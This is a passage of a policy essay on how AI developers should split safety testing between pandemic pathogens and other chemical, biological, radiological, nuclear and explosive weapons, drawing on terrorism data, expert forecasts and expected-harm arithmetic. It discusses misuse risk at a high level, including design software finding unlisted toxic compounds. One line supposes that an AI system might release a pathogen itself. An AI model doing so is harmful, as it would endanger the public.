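They give no example of an attacker who moved from one weapon to the other in this way. The nearest evidence is about skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for a bomb to question how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. The case may show that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work, but it doesn't show that bombers go on to work with viruses.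 If some attackers do rehearse, the natural response is to monitor accounts for suspicious requests in every category, which costs much less than a laboratory trial for each weapon.

### Chemicals that no list names

Jogalekar (2025) argues in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI could weaken existing controls on chemistry, a subject Hersman and Nelson say little about. Governments control chemical weapons partly through lists of known toxic compounds and the ingredients for making them. Jogalekar credits these controls with the fact that no attempt by an amateur to produce a nerve agent has been publicly documented. Design software can search for compounds that have similar effects but appear on no list, so a supplier who checks an order against the lists may see nothing wrong.

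The lists also change slowly, because countries have to agree on each addition. Jogalekar notes that 27 months passed between the first use of Novichok, a family of nerve agents, and its addition to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even an unlisted one, but a new compound could still escape the declarations, inspections and sales checks that depend on the schedules.

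Supporters of concentration treat biology as the field in which knowledge is the main remaining barrier. Jogalekar replies, in effect, that knowledge can also weaken the barrier posed by controls on materials, if it tells an attacker which uncontrolled material could be used instead. Chemistry would then be more like biology than supporters of concentration assume.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Computer predictions may be wrong, and somebody would still have to make and use the compound. Jogalekar claims only that AI makes such attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable" and accepts that mass casualties from home laboratories may not follow. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board was similarly careful in its March 2026 report. It found that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, and that future threats may fall outside the existing schedules.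 It also noted that automated laboratories, which could reduce the need for practical skill, remain most common in advanced research. It recommended that the OPCW monitor these laboratories and learn to assess the risk.

Jogalekar mainly proposes judging chemicals by their effects on the body as well as by their structure, much as Pannu and colleagues would judge pathogens by capability rather than by name. Jogalekar also proposes that treaty bodies use AI to anticipate new agents and get early access to companies' models. Most of this work is the responsibility of inspectors and regulators, so a developer could contribute access to its models and advice without reassigning its virologists.

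Chaudhry and Klein (2024) wanted the US government to require explicit chemical-weapons tests of advanced models before release. They made the proposal in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the same year, the US Department of Homeland Security warned of "known limitations" in both biological and chemical security rules, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Weak rules for DNA suppliers are therefore no reason to assume that the rules for chemicals are strong.

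### Reasons that don't depend on the number of deaths

Some arguments for breadth would hold even if pandemics accounted for nearly all the expected deaths. One concerns a developer's duty. A company that knowingly lets its model help a bomber has wronged the people the bomb kills, even if its work on smallpox is excellent. Most people would say the same of a chemist who gave that help in person. Hersman and Nelson make a similar moral appeal when they invoke the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements about the "fundamental inhumanity" of such weapons.

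The duty not to assist mass killing is broader than the treaties, which ban chemical and biological weapons but not conventional explosives, and which bind states rather than companies. The duty requires a developer to train its models to refuse requests for such help, and to run enough tests to know whether the refusals work. It doesn't require equal spending on every weapon, because a company could meet it for explosives with much less work than for virology.

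Legal liability gives companies their own reason to cover every category. Hersman and Nelson think it probably contributed, along with genuine concern, to the precautions companies have taken so far. Chaudhry and Klein found in 2024 that existing US law left it unclear whether a developer would be liable if someone used its system in an attack. They proposed strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

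Liability may also pull a company's priorities away from the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. In a hypothetical case, a company can pay at most $100 billion in damages. Each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a chemical attack that does $1 billion of harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm each year is $1 million from the chemical attack and $10 million from the pandemic. But if courts held the company fully liable for both, its expected bill would be $1 million for the chemical attack and only $100,000 for the pandemic. A company that set its priorities by legal exposure would therefore put the chemical attack first.

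An attack that kills few people could still damage public trust. Jogalekar warns that even a small rise in successful chemical attacks could disrupt a country's politics and give leaders a pretext to seize power or suspend civil liberties, especially where institutions are unstable or autocratic. An AI company might face particular anger if it had known about a weakness and left it unfixed because the weapon was not deadly enough. But the political response is hard to predict. The United States spent heavily on biodefence after the 2001 anthrax letters, which suggests that a small attack can also lead to more protection.

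The ranking of threats is also uncertain, which is another reason for caution. Nobody has observed an AI-assisted pandemic attack, and experts disagree about states' intentions and how much practical skill matters. A developer that has run fifty biology tests and none on explosives will probably learn more from its first explosives test than from another biology test. If the result is worrying, the developer can adjust its plans before an attack shows that the ranking was wrong.

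Uncertainty about probabilities, however, does not make the possible harms equal. If a pandemic would kill a thousand times as many people as a chemical attack, it accounts for more expected deaths unless it is at least a thousand times less likely. Someone unsure of the odds has good reason to investigate the neglected categories, but not to divide the budget evenly.

### More for other weapons, or less for pathogens

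Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that the other categories deserve some effort with the claim that effort should move to them from pathogens. Suppose nine of a team's ten specialists work on pathogens. The team could act on the first claim by hiring an eleventh to test whether AI models help with explosives, but acting on the second would mean reassigning some of the nine. To justify that, the team would need reason to believe that those specialists would prevent more harm in their new jobs.

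Hersman and Nelson call for a "fundamental rebalancing" so that safety work will "also" address likelier threats. It isn't clear from the article whether they want to move resources, as "rebalancing" suggests, or add them, as "also" suggests. While budgets are growing, companies can give likelier threats a larger share without cutting any work on pandemics. But when a resource is fixed, such as the weeks available for testing before a release, more work on likelier threats means less on pandemics.

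Most of the arguments support only the first claim. The technical differences between weapons show that each needs a test, and the duty not to assist killing shows that each needs a safeguard, but neither is a reason to do less work on viruses. Public trust is a reason to avoid obvious gaps. The rehearsal argument even depends on a biological attack being the worst outcome, since that is why the earlier plot matters. All nine specialists could pay closer attention to states while still working on pathogens.

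The argument from likelihood could support moving effort from pathogens to other categories if AI made smaller attacks so much more common that preventing them saved more lives. Uncertainty could also support the move where work on pathogens has reached diminishing returns and another category has received almost no work. Liability is a third reason, but it reflects what a company could lose and is a poor guide to what would protect the public. Hersman and Nelson don't estimate uplift or compare returns, which they would need to do to complete the first two arguments.

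They do expect better intelligence to give a clearer picture of the threats, and McCallum, an official with access to such intelligence, has since put biology first. In October 2026 he said that AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was the misuse case to which he would "attach greatest weight", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He also said that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for 25 years and had not found them easy to get. His judgement gives no support to moving effort out of biology. But it does not endorse concentrating on pandemic pathogens, because he was comparing bioweapons with misuses such as cyberattacks, propaganda and drones, and the word "bioweapons" includes agents that do not spread.

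## A minimum for every category, and doubts about the whole threat

A developer can accept that every CBRNe weapon needs some attention and still treat pandemics as the worst case. Such a developer would train its models to refuse help with any of these weapons, watch accounts for suspicious requests, and test each new model briefly in every category. It would reserve laboratory trials and its strictest classifiers for pandemic pathogens, because those measures are the most expensive and interfere most with legitimate research.

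In theory, this compromise takes little time away from pandemic pathogens. Suppose a team has 50 weeks of specialists' time before a release. If it spends two weeks on each of the other five kinds of weapon (chemical, radiological, nuclear, explosive and non-transmissible biological), it still has 40 weeks for pandemic pathogens. This gives supporters of breadth a test for explosives while keeping most of the time for the threat that supporters of concentration put first. It is harder to decide what each two-week test must achieve and what should happen if the result is bad.

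### Setting the minimum

Raman and colleagues' paper contains many of the rules a developer would need to carry out this compromise, although they don't argue for it and their 25-point threshold treats all CBRN weapons alike. They recommend starting with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that take little time or money to run. If a model's score suggests dangerous ability, specialists then question the model at length, using sensitive details that a public test has to leave out.

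A small gain in what novices can do should lead to deeper testing and more work on safeguards, but it is not intolerable in itself. Raman and colleagues give the example of a 10% improvement in accuracy. They worry that if any measurable gain counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look carefully for gains.

For tests that compare novices with experts, they set the threshold halfway between the novices' unaided score and the experts' score, and require a gain of at least ten points. If novices score 30 out of 100 unaided and experts score 70, a model that raises novices to 50 meets the threshold. If novices already score 60 and experts 76, a rise to 68 reaches the halfway point but is a gain of only eight points, so it doesn't count. Setting the threshold halfway leaves a margin of safety before a model makes novices as capable as experts.

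Uncertain results call for more testing. Suppose a trial estimates a gain of 15 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 28. The estimate is below 25, but the interval extends above it, so Raman and colleagues would want a larger trial before anyone relied on the result. Brief tests with few participants usually produce wide intervals. Two weeks of work on chemical weapons may therefore show that a model needs more testing, but will seldom show that it is safe.

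If a model scores highly in every category, the team also can't use the benchmarks to decide where to look harder. Raman and colleagues report that leading models had already matched PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry by 2024, and beaten them on some tasks. In the example above, three follow-up studies of ten weeks each would reduce the time for pandemic pathogens from 40 weeks to ten, and the compromise would amount to broad coverage. To prevent this, the developer has to decide in advance that a high score in chemistry will lead to a smaller follow-up than the same score in virology. That decision depends on how much harm each weapon could do, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

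Raman and colleagues also suggest ranking threats by how few workable defences exist against them, starting with those that have the fewest. They use this test to compare CBRN weapons with cyberattacks, since physical defences take longer to build than software patches, but a developer could also apply it within CBRNe. They then consider a looser standard for weapons whose materials are scarce. A novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the material, as is probably true of nuclear weapons. They decline to rely on this because nobody has dependable estimates of such chances.

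### A minimum on paper

When a release is running late, the two weeks of work on radiological weapons are the easiest to cut. The policy still lists the category, and outsiders can't see that the work was dropped. Raman and colleagues found a similar gap in the wording of Google's 2024 safety framework. It dealt with CBRN weapons as a group but described every risk in terms of biological attacks.

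A minimum is easier to enforce if the policy states which test each category gets, how often, who grades it and what score leads to a follow-up. Without some outside check, a company can describe almost any division of effort as a minimum for every category. Raman and colleagues want developers to report their results, and the limits of their tests, to regulators, auditors or internal review boards. They also cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts thought third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

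### Mauroni's reply to both camps

Those who favor concentration, breadth or a compromise between them all assume that AI-assisted attacks deserve a substantial effort. Al Mauroni disputes this in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a 2026 reply to Hersman and Nelson's article and to another by the physician Junaid Nabi.

Mauroni supposes, for the sake of argument, that a very capable AI model with no safeguards tells an angry loner with a high-school education how to make a chemical or biological weapon and where to buy equipment. The loner would still have to produce something that works, handle it safely, carry it to a public place and release it, all without alerting the police. Mauroni thinks most people in that position would buy a rifle instead. States with weapons programmes already have agents that serve their purposes, and an ordinary agent may be harder to trace than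 an engineered one. He challenges readers to name a terrorist group that has both the ability and the intention to develop such weapons with AI.

Mauroni takes his account of the technical obstacles from *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005), which lists five requirements: obtaining the right strain, handling it correctly, growing it so that it keeps the desired properties, storing it and scaling up production, and dispersing it. He accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle three. But he regards obtaining the strain and dispersing it as the big obstacles, and complains that warnings about AI leave them out.

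Mauroni understates this concession. The three steps he concedes consist mostly of know-how, which supporters of concentration regard as the main remaining barrier. The other two steps also protect less against some threats than others, since dispersal matters much less for a contagious disease than for anthrax or a nerve agent.

Obtaining the strain has become easier for some viruses. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks later in 2026 recalls producing live poliovirus almost 20 years ago, as a 19-year-old intern, from DNA that arrived by post. The same writer says difficulty varies greatly between viruses and calls smallpox "fiendishly tricky". Mauroni's two obstacles are therefore most reassuring about agents that do not spread. If he is right about these obstacles, they weaken the case for covering every category more than the case for concentrating on the most severe pathogens. His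 point about motive favours broad coverage, because if attackers prefer guns and bombs, that is a reason to keep testing models on explosives.

Mauroni would spend the money on natural pandemics, which he considers far more likely, and on common security standards for laboratories. He also thinks intelligence agencies could find and stop the people seeking such weapons more easily than governments could regulate AI.

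### The earlier dispute over bioterrorism

Leitenberg wrote when bioterrorism had become a major American fear. According to the foreword to his study, the US government had set aside almost $30 billion to counter it in the four years after September 11 and the anthrax letters, with hardly any analysis of the threat. Leitenberg argued that earlier assessments had counted hoaxes as biological events, exaggerated the likely casualties, and credited terrorists with abilities that only states had shown.

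The two groups that had tried hardest had achieved little. Aum Shinrikyo never obtained virulent strains and apparently couldn't work successfully with the ones it had. Al-Qaida seems not to have begun laboratory work before American forces arrived in Afghanistan.

Leitenberg also examined the assumptions behind official exercises. Dark Winter, a June 2001 smallpox exercise, assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. After three rounds of infection, a single case leads to 1,000 new cases at the higher rate and 27 at the lower one. An exercise in 2000 apparently used a rate of ten for pneumonic plague, whose historical average is one. These rates made the players almost certain to fail, whatever they did. Scenarios in which AI helps cause a pandemic need the same check of their assumptions before anyone uses them to set priorities.

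Gerald Epstein gave the best reply to Leitenberg at the time, in testimony to Congress in February 2005. He argued that what terrorists could do that year mattered less than what they would be able to do once new defences were ready, because the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" bring weapons within their reach. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" was longer than "several" years. The record so far supports Leitenberg, since no terrorist group has caused mass casualties with a biological weapon in the two decades since.

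Epstein's reasoning still applies to AI developers, who also have to build safeguards before a dangerous ability arrives. Even Leitenberg allowed that a group might succeed if it recruited highly experienced professionals, though he saw no evidence that any group had done so. A model that could do much of what such a professional does would therefore weaken his case.

Leitenberg also thought that exaggeration did harm. He argued that American officials aroused the interest of al-Qaida's leaders by talking in 1996 and 1997 about how easy biological weapons were to make. AI companies run a similar risk when they publicise their models' dangerous abilities, although outsiders need some of the same information to check the companies' safeguards.

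Leitenberg (2006) also argued in *Bioterrorism, hyped*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, that spending on bioterrorism neglected other health threats. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS together were killing about five million people a year, and a measles vaccination cost 30 cents. He estimated that at least $33 billion had been spent on bioterrorism since 2002, and argued that most of it prepared for the wrong contingency, when an influenza pandemic like that of 1918 could kill hundreds of millions.

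### Natural pandemics and engineered agents

Mauroni wants more money for natural pandemics, but Nabi's *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) argues that they already crowd out defences against deliberate attacks. American strategy treats natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks as one problem needing largely the same defences. Nabi thinks this made sense until AI and synthetic biology let attackers design around those defences.

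He gives three examples. Health authorities look for new variants of known pathogens in samples from patients, so they might miss a designed agent unlike anything in their records. To catch an attacker early, they would need to watch orders for synthetic DNA and sales of laboratory equipment. Stockpiled drugs and existing vaccines may fail if someone has altered a virus to resist them. And a government has to find out who was behind an attack to respond or deter the next one, whereas a natural outbreak has no culprit.

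The point about detection is the weakest for now. Nabi himself reports that current tools can't create a pandemic pathogen from scratch. The War on the Rocks bioengineer describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers used AI to design whole viruses, after removing viruses that infect humans from the training data. Only designs at least 92% identical to an existing virus worked. A surveillance system that looks for relatives of known viruses would have a good chance of recognising designs that similar.

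Altered viruses that resist treatment are a more immediate concern. The same author says AI already lets moderately skilled people make such changes, but still concludes that the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses is the cornerstone of defence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also keeps the combined approach and calls for protection against biological threats "no matter what the source". The Commission expects AI to help by sorting surveillance data faster and at lower cost.

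Nabi's budget figures do not show that the two tasks have to compete for money. He puts US spending on pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in the 2024 fiscal year and asks for at least $8 million to $10 million a year for government work on AI safety. Ten million dollars is about 0.05% of that spending, so Congress could pay for the work without noticeably reducing pandemic preparedness. His other proposals, such as a federal system for screening DNA orders, would presumably cost more.

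Mauroni agrees that "biodefense" covers too many different tasks but rejects Nabi's proposal to consolidate the work in existing agencies, including a Homeland Security office that Mauroni describes as defunct. Mauroni prefers specialised programmes with separate goals.

The distinction between the two tasks also limits Mauroni's own argument about money. Congress or a charity can choose between funding influenza vaccines and funding tests of AI models, but an AI company that cancels a virology trial is unlikely to spend the savings on vaccines. Its realistic alternatives are other tests and safeguards, or none.

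### The evidence at the end of 2024

Mauroni and Leitenberg rely mainly on history and on how difficult an attack is in practice. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues instead reviewed the published studies of AI and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate biological risk. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and would have to pay for stricter tests. Others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

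Four studies tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The first, with about a dozen students, reported alarming results but had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study of 45 people and an OpenAI study of 100 each had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail to judge whether the result was significant. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the last three studies.

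These results do not show that the chatbots were useless. A result that isn't significant means chance could explain the difference, and small studies can miss real effects. People in the RAND study worked in teams, so the graders had fewer than 45 plans to compare. Peppin and colleagues were right that the studies gave no good evidence of danger, but they were also too small to be strongly reassuring.

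Written plans cover only the early part of an attack, so Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to study the whole chain, from the first idea through materials, skills and laboratory access to release. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They also reviewed specialised biological AI tools and judged them too unreliable to pose much danger at the time. But a table in their paper, adapted from a 2018 National Academies report, is less reassuring than their general conclusion. It rates the barrier to creating a new pathogen as high, but the barrier to making a known virus as only medium.

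Peppin and colleagues said that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible". Their review predates the models of 2025 and 2026, and later trials, including one in which novices did laboratory work, have tested its conclusions.

### Low odds and past failures

Mauroni asks what the probabilities are but doesn't offer any. Even a low probability would not be enough to dismiss the threat, because expected harm also depends on how many people an attack could kill. To rebut an argument from severity, a sceptic has to show that the attack is so unlikely that its expected harm is low despite its scale, or that AI safeguards would do little to prevent it.

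Severity, however, is not a reason to fund AI safeguards over Mauroni's preferred alternative, influenza vaccines, because natural pandemics can also kill millions and are more likely. Supporters of safeguards have to show that the next dollar of public money would prevent more harm if spent on them than on vaccines. That is plausible if the work receives as little money as Nabi says, but neither he nor Mauroni compares the returns.

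The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida are good evidence about what such groups could do with the tools of their time. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews past attacks by rogue groups and argues that AI may quickly change what such groups can do. It quotes warnings from Amodei and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, but these warnings are not evidence that the change has happened.

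The War on the Rocks article reports more concrete evidence. In 2022, about one in a thousand AI-designed proteins of a certain kind worked in the laboratory. By 2025 about half did, so a small team could make progress that had previously been out of its reach. The article predicts that producing a novel virus with chosen properties will keep requiring fewer people and less money. Designing a protein is a long way from causing a pandemic, and the article says that for now any route to releasing an AI-designed virus requires a trained technician. Tens of thousands of people have those skills. This evidence supports concern about small teams and trained scientists much more than concern about Mauroni's angry loner.

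Mauroni's question about who is trying also has a partial answer. According to the same article, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This may indicate bad intentions, but a scientist might also hide a location because the service isn't available there. The cases do not identify a terrorist group or a state programme, so his challenge still stands.

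The sceptics have a stronger case when they question whether chatbots are the right place to intervene. The bioengineer thinks stronger safeguards on the leading general models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the tools that matter most for design are specialised and much cheaper to build. Peppin and colleagues had also urged researchers to pay more attention to models made for biology. A chatbot developer can't address the risk from those models by moving its testers from one type of weapon to another.

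Physical controls are another option. Mauroni wants better laboratory security, while Nabi and the bioengineer think the best point to stop an attacker is when they order synthetic DNA. Both measures would also hinder an attacker who did not use AI.

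## How much of the expected harm lies in the worst case

Comparing the expected harm from two weapons requires a probability and a death toll for each. For explosives and chemical weapons, past attacks give a rough idea of both numbers. As far as anyone knows, nobody has caused a pandemic on purpose, so estimates for the worst case have to come from natural outbreaks and forecasts.

### Deaths from past attacks and past pandemics

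The Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre START built from news reports, lists more than 95,000 bombings since 1970. Even at an average of one death each, they would have killed more than 95,000 people. The worst bombings kill hundreds. A truck bomb in Mogadishu killed nearly 600 people in October 2017.

START records the other four categories separately. Its *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covered 517 ideologically motivated events between 1990 and 2016, including plots and failed attempts. The database's successor, which runs to 2024, has 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks (Binder 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). CBRN agents killed at least 546 people in these attacks, about 16 a year, and injured at least 5,845. The true totals are probably higher, because public sources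 don't give the number of deaths for 28 of the attacks.

Attackers used chemical agents in 83.5% of the cases and biological agents in only 28 cases. Every biological attack or attempt in the database since 2011 has involved a toxin, and the last radiological one was in 2009.

An earlier edition of the database, which covers attacks up to 2020, attributed 965 deaths to chemical agents, 19 to biological agents and none to radiological or nuclear material. Its total is higher than Binder's, probably because it included people killed by explosions in attacks that also released a gas. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* reports only 44 chemical deaths. Researchers evidently differ about what to count, but by all these figures chemical terrorism has killed far fewer people than bombs, and biological terrorism appears to have killed fewer still.

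START's main database mostly leaves out crimes with no ideological motive, such as poisonings for revenge. Binder describes a pilot database of 71 such crimes, most of them between 2014 and 2023, which killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. START's records of individual attackers also include 12 criminals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in total. Only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. People with little training can evidently kill with chemicals and toxins. This is a reason to take the less dramatic weapons seriously, but it also suggests that many such attackers need no help from AI.

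The Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995 is the usual reference case for what a determined group can do with a chemical weapon. Members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five trains during the morning rush hour. The death toll is usually given as 14, up from 13 before another victim died in 2020. More than 5,000 people sought medical treatment, although many were frightened rather than poisoned. The much lower figures in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* closely match those for the cult's earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto in 1994, so they may be for that attack instead.

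Aum had a great deal of money, trained chemists and its own production plant. A month after its Tokyo attack, the Oklahoma City bomber killed more than ten times as many people with far fewer resources. This difference helps explain why most terrorists choose explosives, and why a chemical attack that kills 50 people would be severe by historical standards.

Natural pandemics have killed many more people than the CBRN attacks Binder counted. By common estimates, the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people, and the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million. COVID-19's seven million recorded deaths are about 13,000 times Binder's total for 35 years of attacks.

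### What a record without a deliberate pandemic can show

If the chance of a deliberate pandemic had been 0.5% in each of the 80 years since 1945, the chance of having none in that time would have been about 67%. With an annual chance of one in a million, it would have been 99.99%. Eighty years without a deliberate pandemic therefore favour the lower annual chance by only about three to two, although the two differ by a factor of 5,000. The record is stronger evidence against high estimates, since at 5% a year the chance of having no deliberate pandemic would have been less than 2%.

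This calculation also assumes a constant probability, which is the point in dispute, since AI or cheaper laboratory methods may be changing what a small group can do.

Forecasters have had trouble deciding which past events to count. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes this disagreement among participants in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some counted only successful uses of biological weapons, while others wanted to include attempts, or cases in which someone would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained it. Most counted only events as severe as the question specified, which gave a historical rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. A forecast of zero would mean that the event is impossible, so the forecasters had to rely on judgement.

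Many researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory or vaccine-trial accident. If they are right, human error has already caused a pandemic, but we could learn almost nothing from it about how many people want to cause one.

### Forecasts of epidemics with and without AI

The most detailed estimates of AI's effect come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions about AI.

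The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

Participants also considered a world in which AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, and if governments required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures removed about 90% of the estimated increase above the baseline. The combined figure supports spending on safeguards, but it doesn't show how much of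 the reduction AI companies could achieve on their own.

The institute later questioned another panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of a 0.3% chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. By then, o3 had met the condition under which the earlier experts forecast 1.5%. The comparison is limited because the panels and definitions differed, but it suggests that people may react less to a new AI capability than they predict they will.

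Panel members then learned that AI had not significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial. Among the 65 who answered again, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. If a future trial found that AI had raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would be 0.7%.

Forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the panel gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Expected harm depends on the average, which high forecasts can pull well above the median. For example, forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% have a median of 0.3% and an average of about 0.44%. Parry and colleagues' definition also covers accidental releases, so the chance of a deliberate attack should be lower than these forecasts.

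Neither survey gives the expected size of the epidemic, only a minimum. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates both its probability and its size for one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus. The model combines six estimates:

- how many people have each level of training;
- what share of them could make a virus;
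- what share of those would get caught or fail for other practical reasons;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti estimates that without AI there is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, and 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise influenza, and also helps attackers plan, the estimates rise to about 1% and 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000 deaths.

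Righetti's estimate of deaths with AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The estimate of how many capable people would try is especially hard to check, because hardly anyone has tried. For wet-lab biologists with doctorates, Righetti uses about 0.3 attempts per million people a year. Mauroni's objection that people with the skills rarely have the motive is in effect a claim that this rate is too high. If every group made a tenth as many attempts, Righetti's estimate of deaths would also fall to a tenth.

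### Engineered pathogens, nuclear war and the wider survey

The 2022 tournament covered much larger disasters. Its 169 forecasters included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Williams reports that the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. The biological risk experts gave 3% and 1%.

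The experts' extinction estimate is 100 times higher, but only seven of them answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited experts partly for their interest in existential risk. The experts' median forecast was also that no state or other group would carry out a biological attack killing more than 100,000 people before 2050. Williams suggests that the experts may not have considered these answers together, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

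Superforecasters expected that, by 2050, non-state groups would carry out 0.038 biological attacks that each killed more than 100,000 people, and states would carry out 0.15. Over 28 years, that is roughly a 0.14% chance a year for groups and 0.5% for states. On these estimates, most of the danger comes from states, which may not need a commercial chatbot to carry out such an attack.

Both groups considered nuclear weapons more dangerous than biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the tournament's questions, which covered the use of a single weapon as well as catastrophe and extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, five times the figure for engineered pathogens. A later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*,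 found that experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, while superforecasters gave a much lower figure. Severity alone therefore can't explain why an AI developer should put pandemics ahead of nuclear war, so the reason has to be that the developer can do more about pandemics.

Another survey produced much higher estimates because it asked a broader question. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Over three rounds, the experts rated the risks they knew about, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

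The survey's weapons category covers malware, autonomous weapons and all of CBRNe. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify. The survey shows that many AI experts worry about weapons, but it doesn't help decide how to divide effort between viruses and explosives.

Even with precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. People who answer such questions may avoid very small percentages. But the choice between pathogens and other weapons can depend on whether a probability is one in 200 or one in a million, and the survey can't measure such differences. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

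It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust most. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Participants who had done well on these did not hold any particular view of long-term risks. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI, giving only a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A rule that always predicted no change outperformed individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Estimates of a 0.3% and a 0.003% annual chance of a pandemic attack will both look right as long as no attack happens.

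### An illustrative comparison

The figures in this comparison are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a pathogen attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. A chemical or explosive attack has a 20% chance each year and would kill 50. The expected deaths are:

- pathogen attack: 0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 a year;
- chemical or explosive attack: 0.2 × 50 = 10 a year.

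Halving the chance of the chemical or explosive attack would save five expected deaths a year. Cutting the annual chance of the pathogen attack from 0.5% to 0.49995%, a relative cut of 0.01%, would save the same number. The two attacks would do equal expected harm only if the pathogen attack had a one-in-a-million chance each year, which is the smaller attack's 10 expected deaths a year divided by the pandemic's 10,000,000 deaths.

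The break-even point would rise to one in 10,000 if AI-assisted bombings killed 1,000 people a year instead of 10, and it would also rise if the pandemic were less deadly. The table shows expected deaths per year for several epidemic probabilities and sizes. The first column uses the minimum in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, and the middle column uses Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

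| Annual probability | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the example) | 500 | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| 0.3% (median in both surveys) | 300 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 0.005% (lower quartile in Parry and colleagues) | 5 | 125 | 500 |
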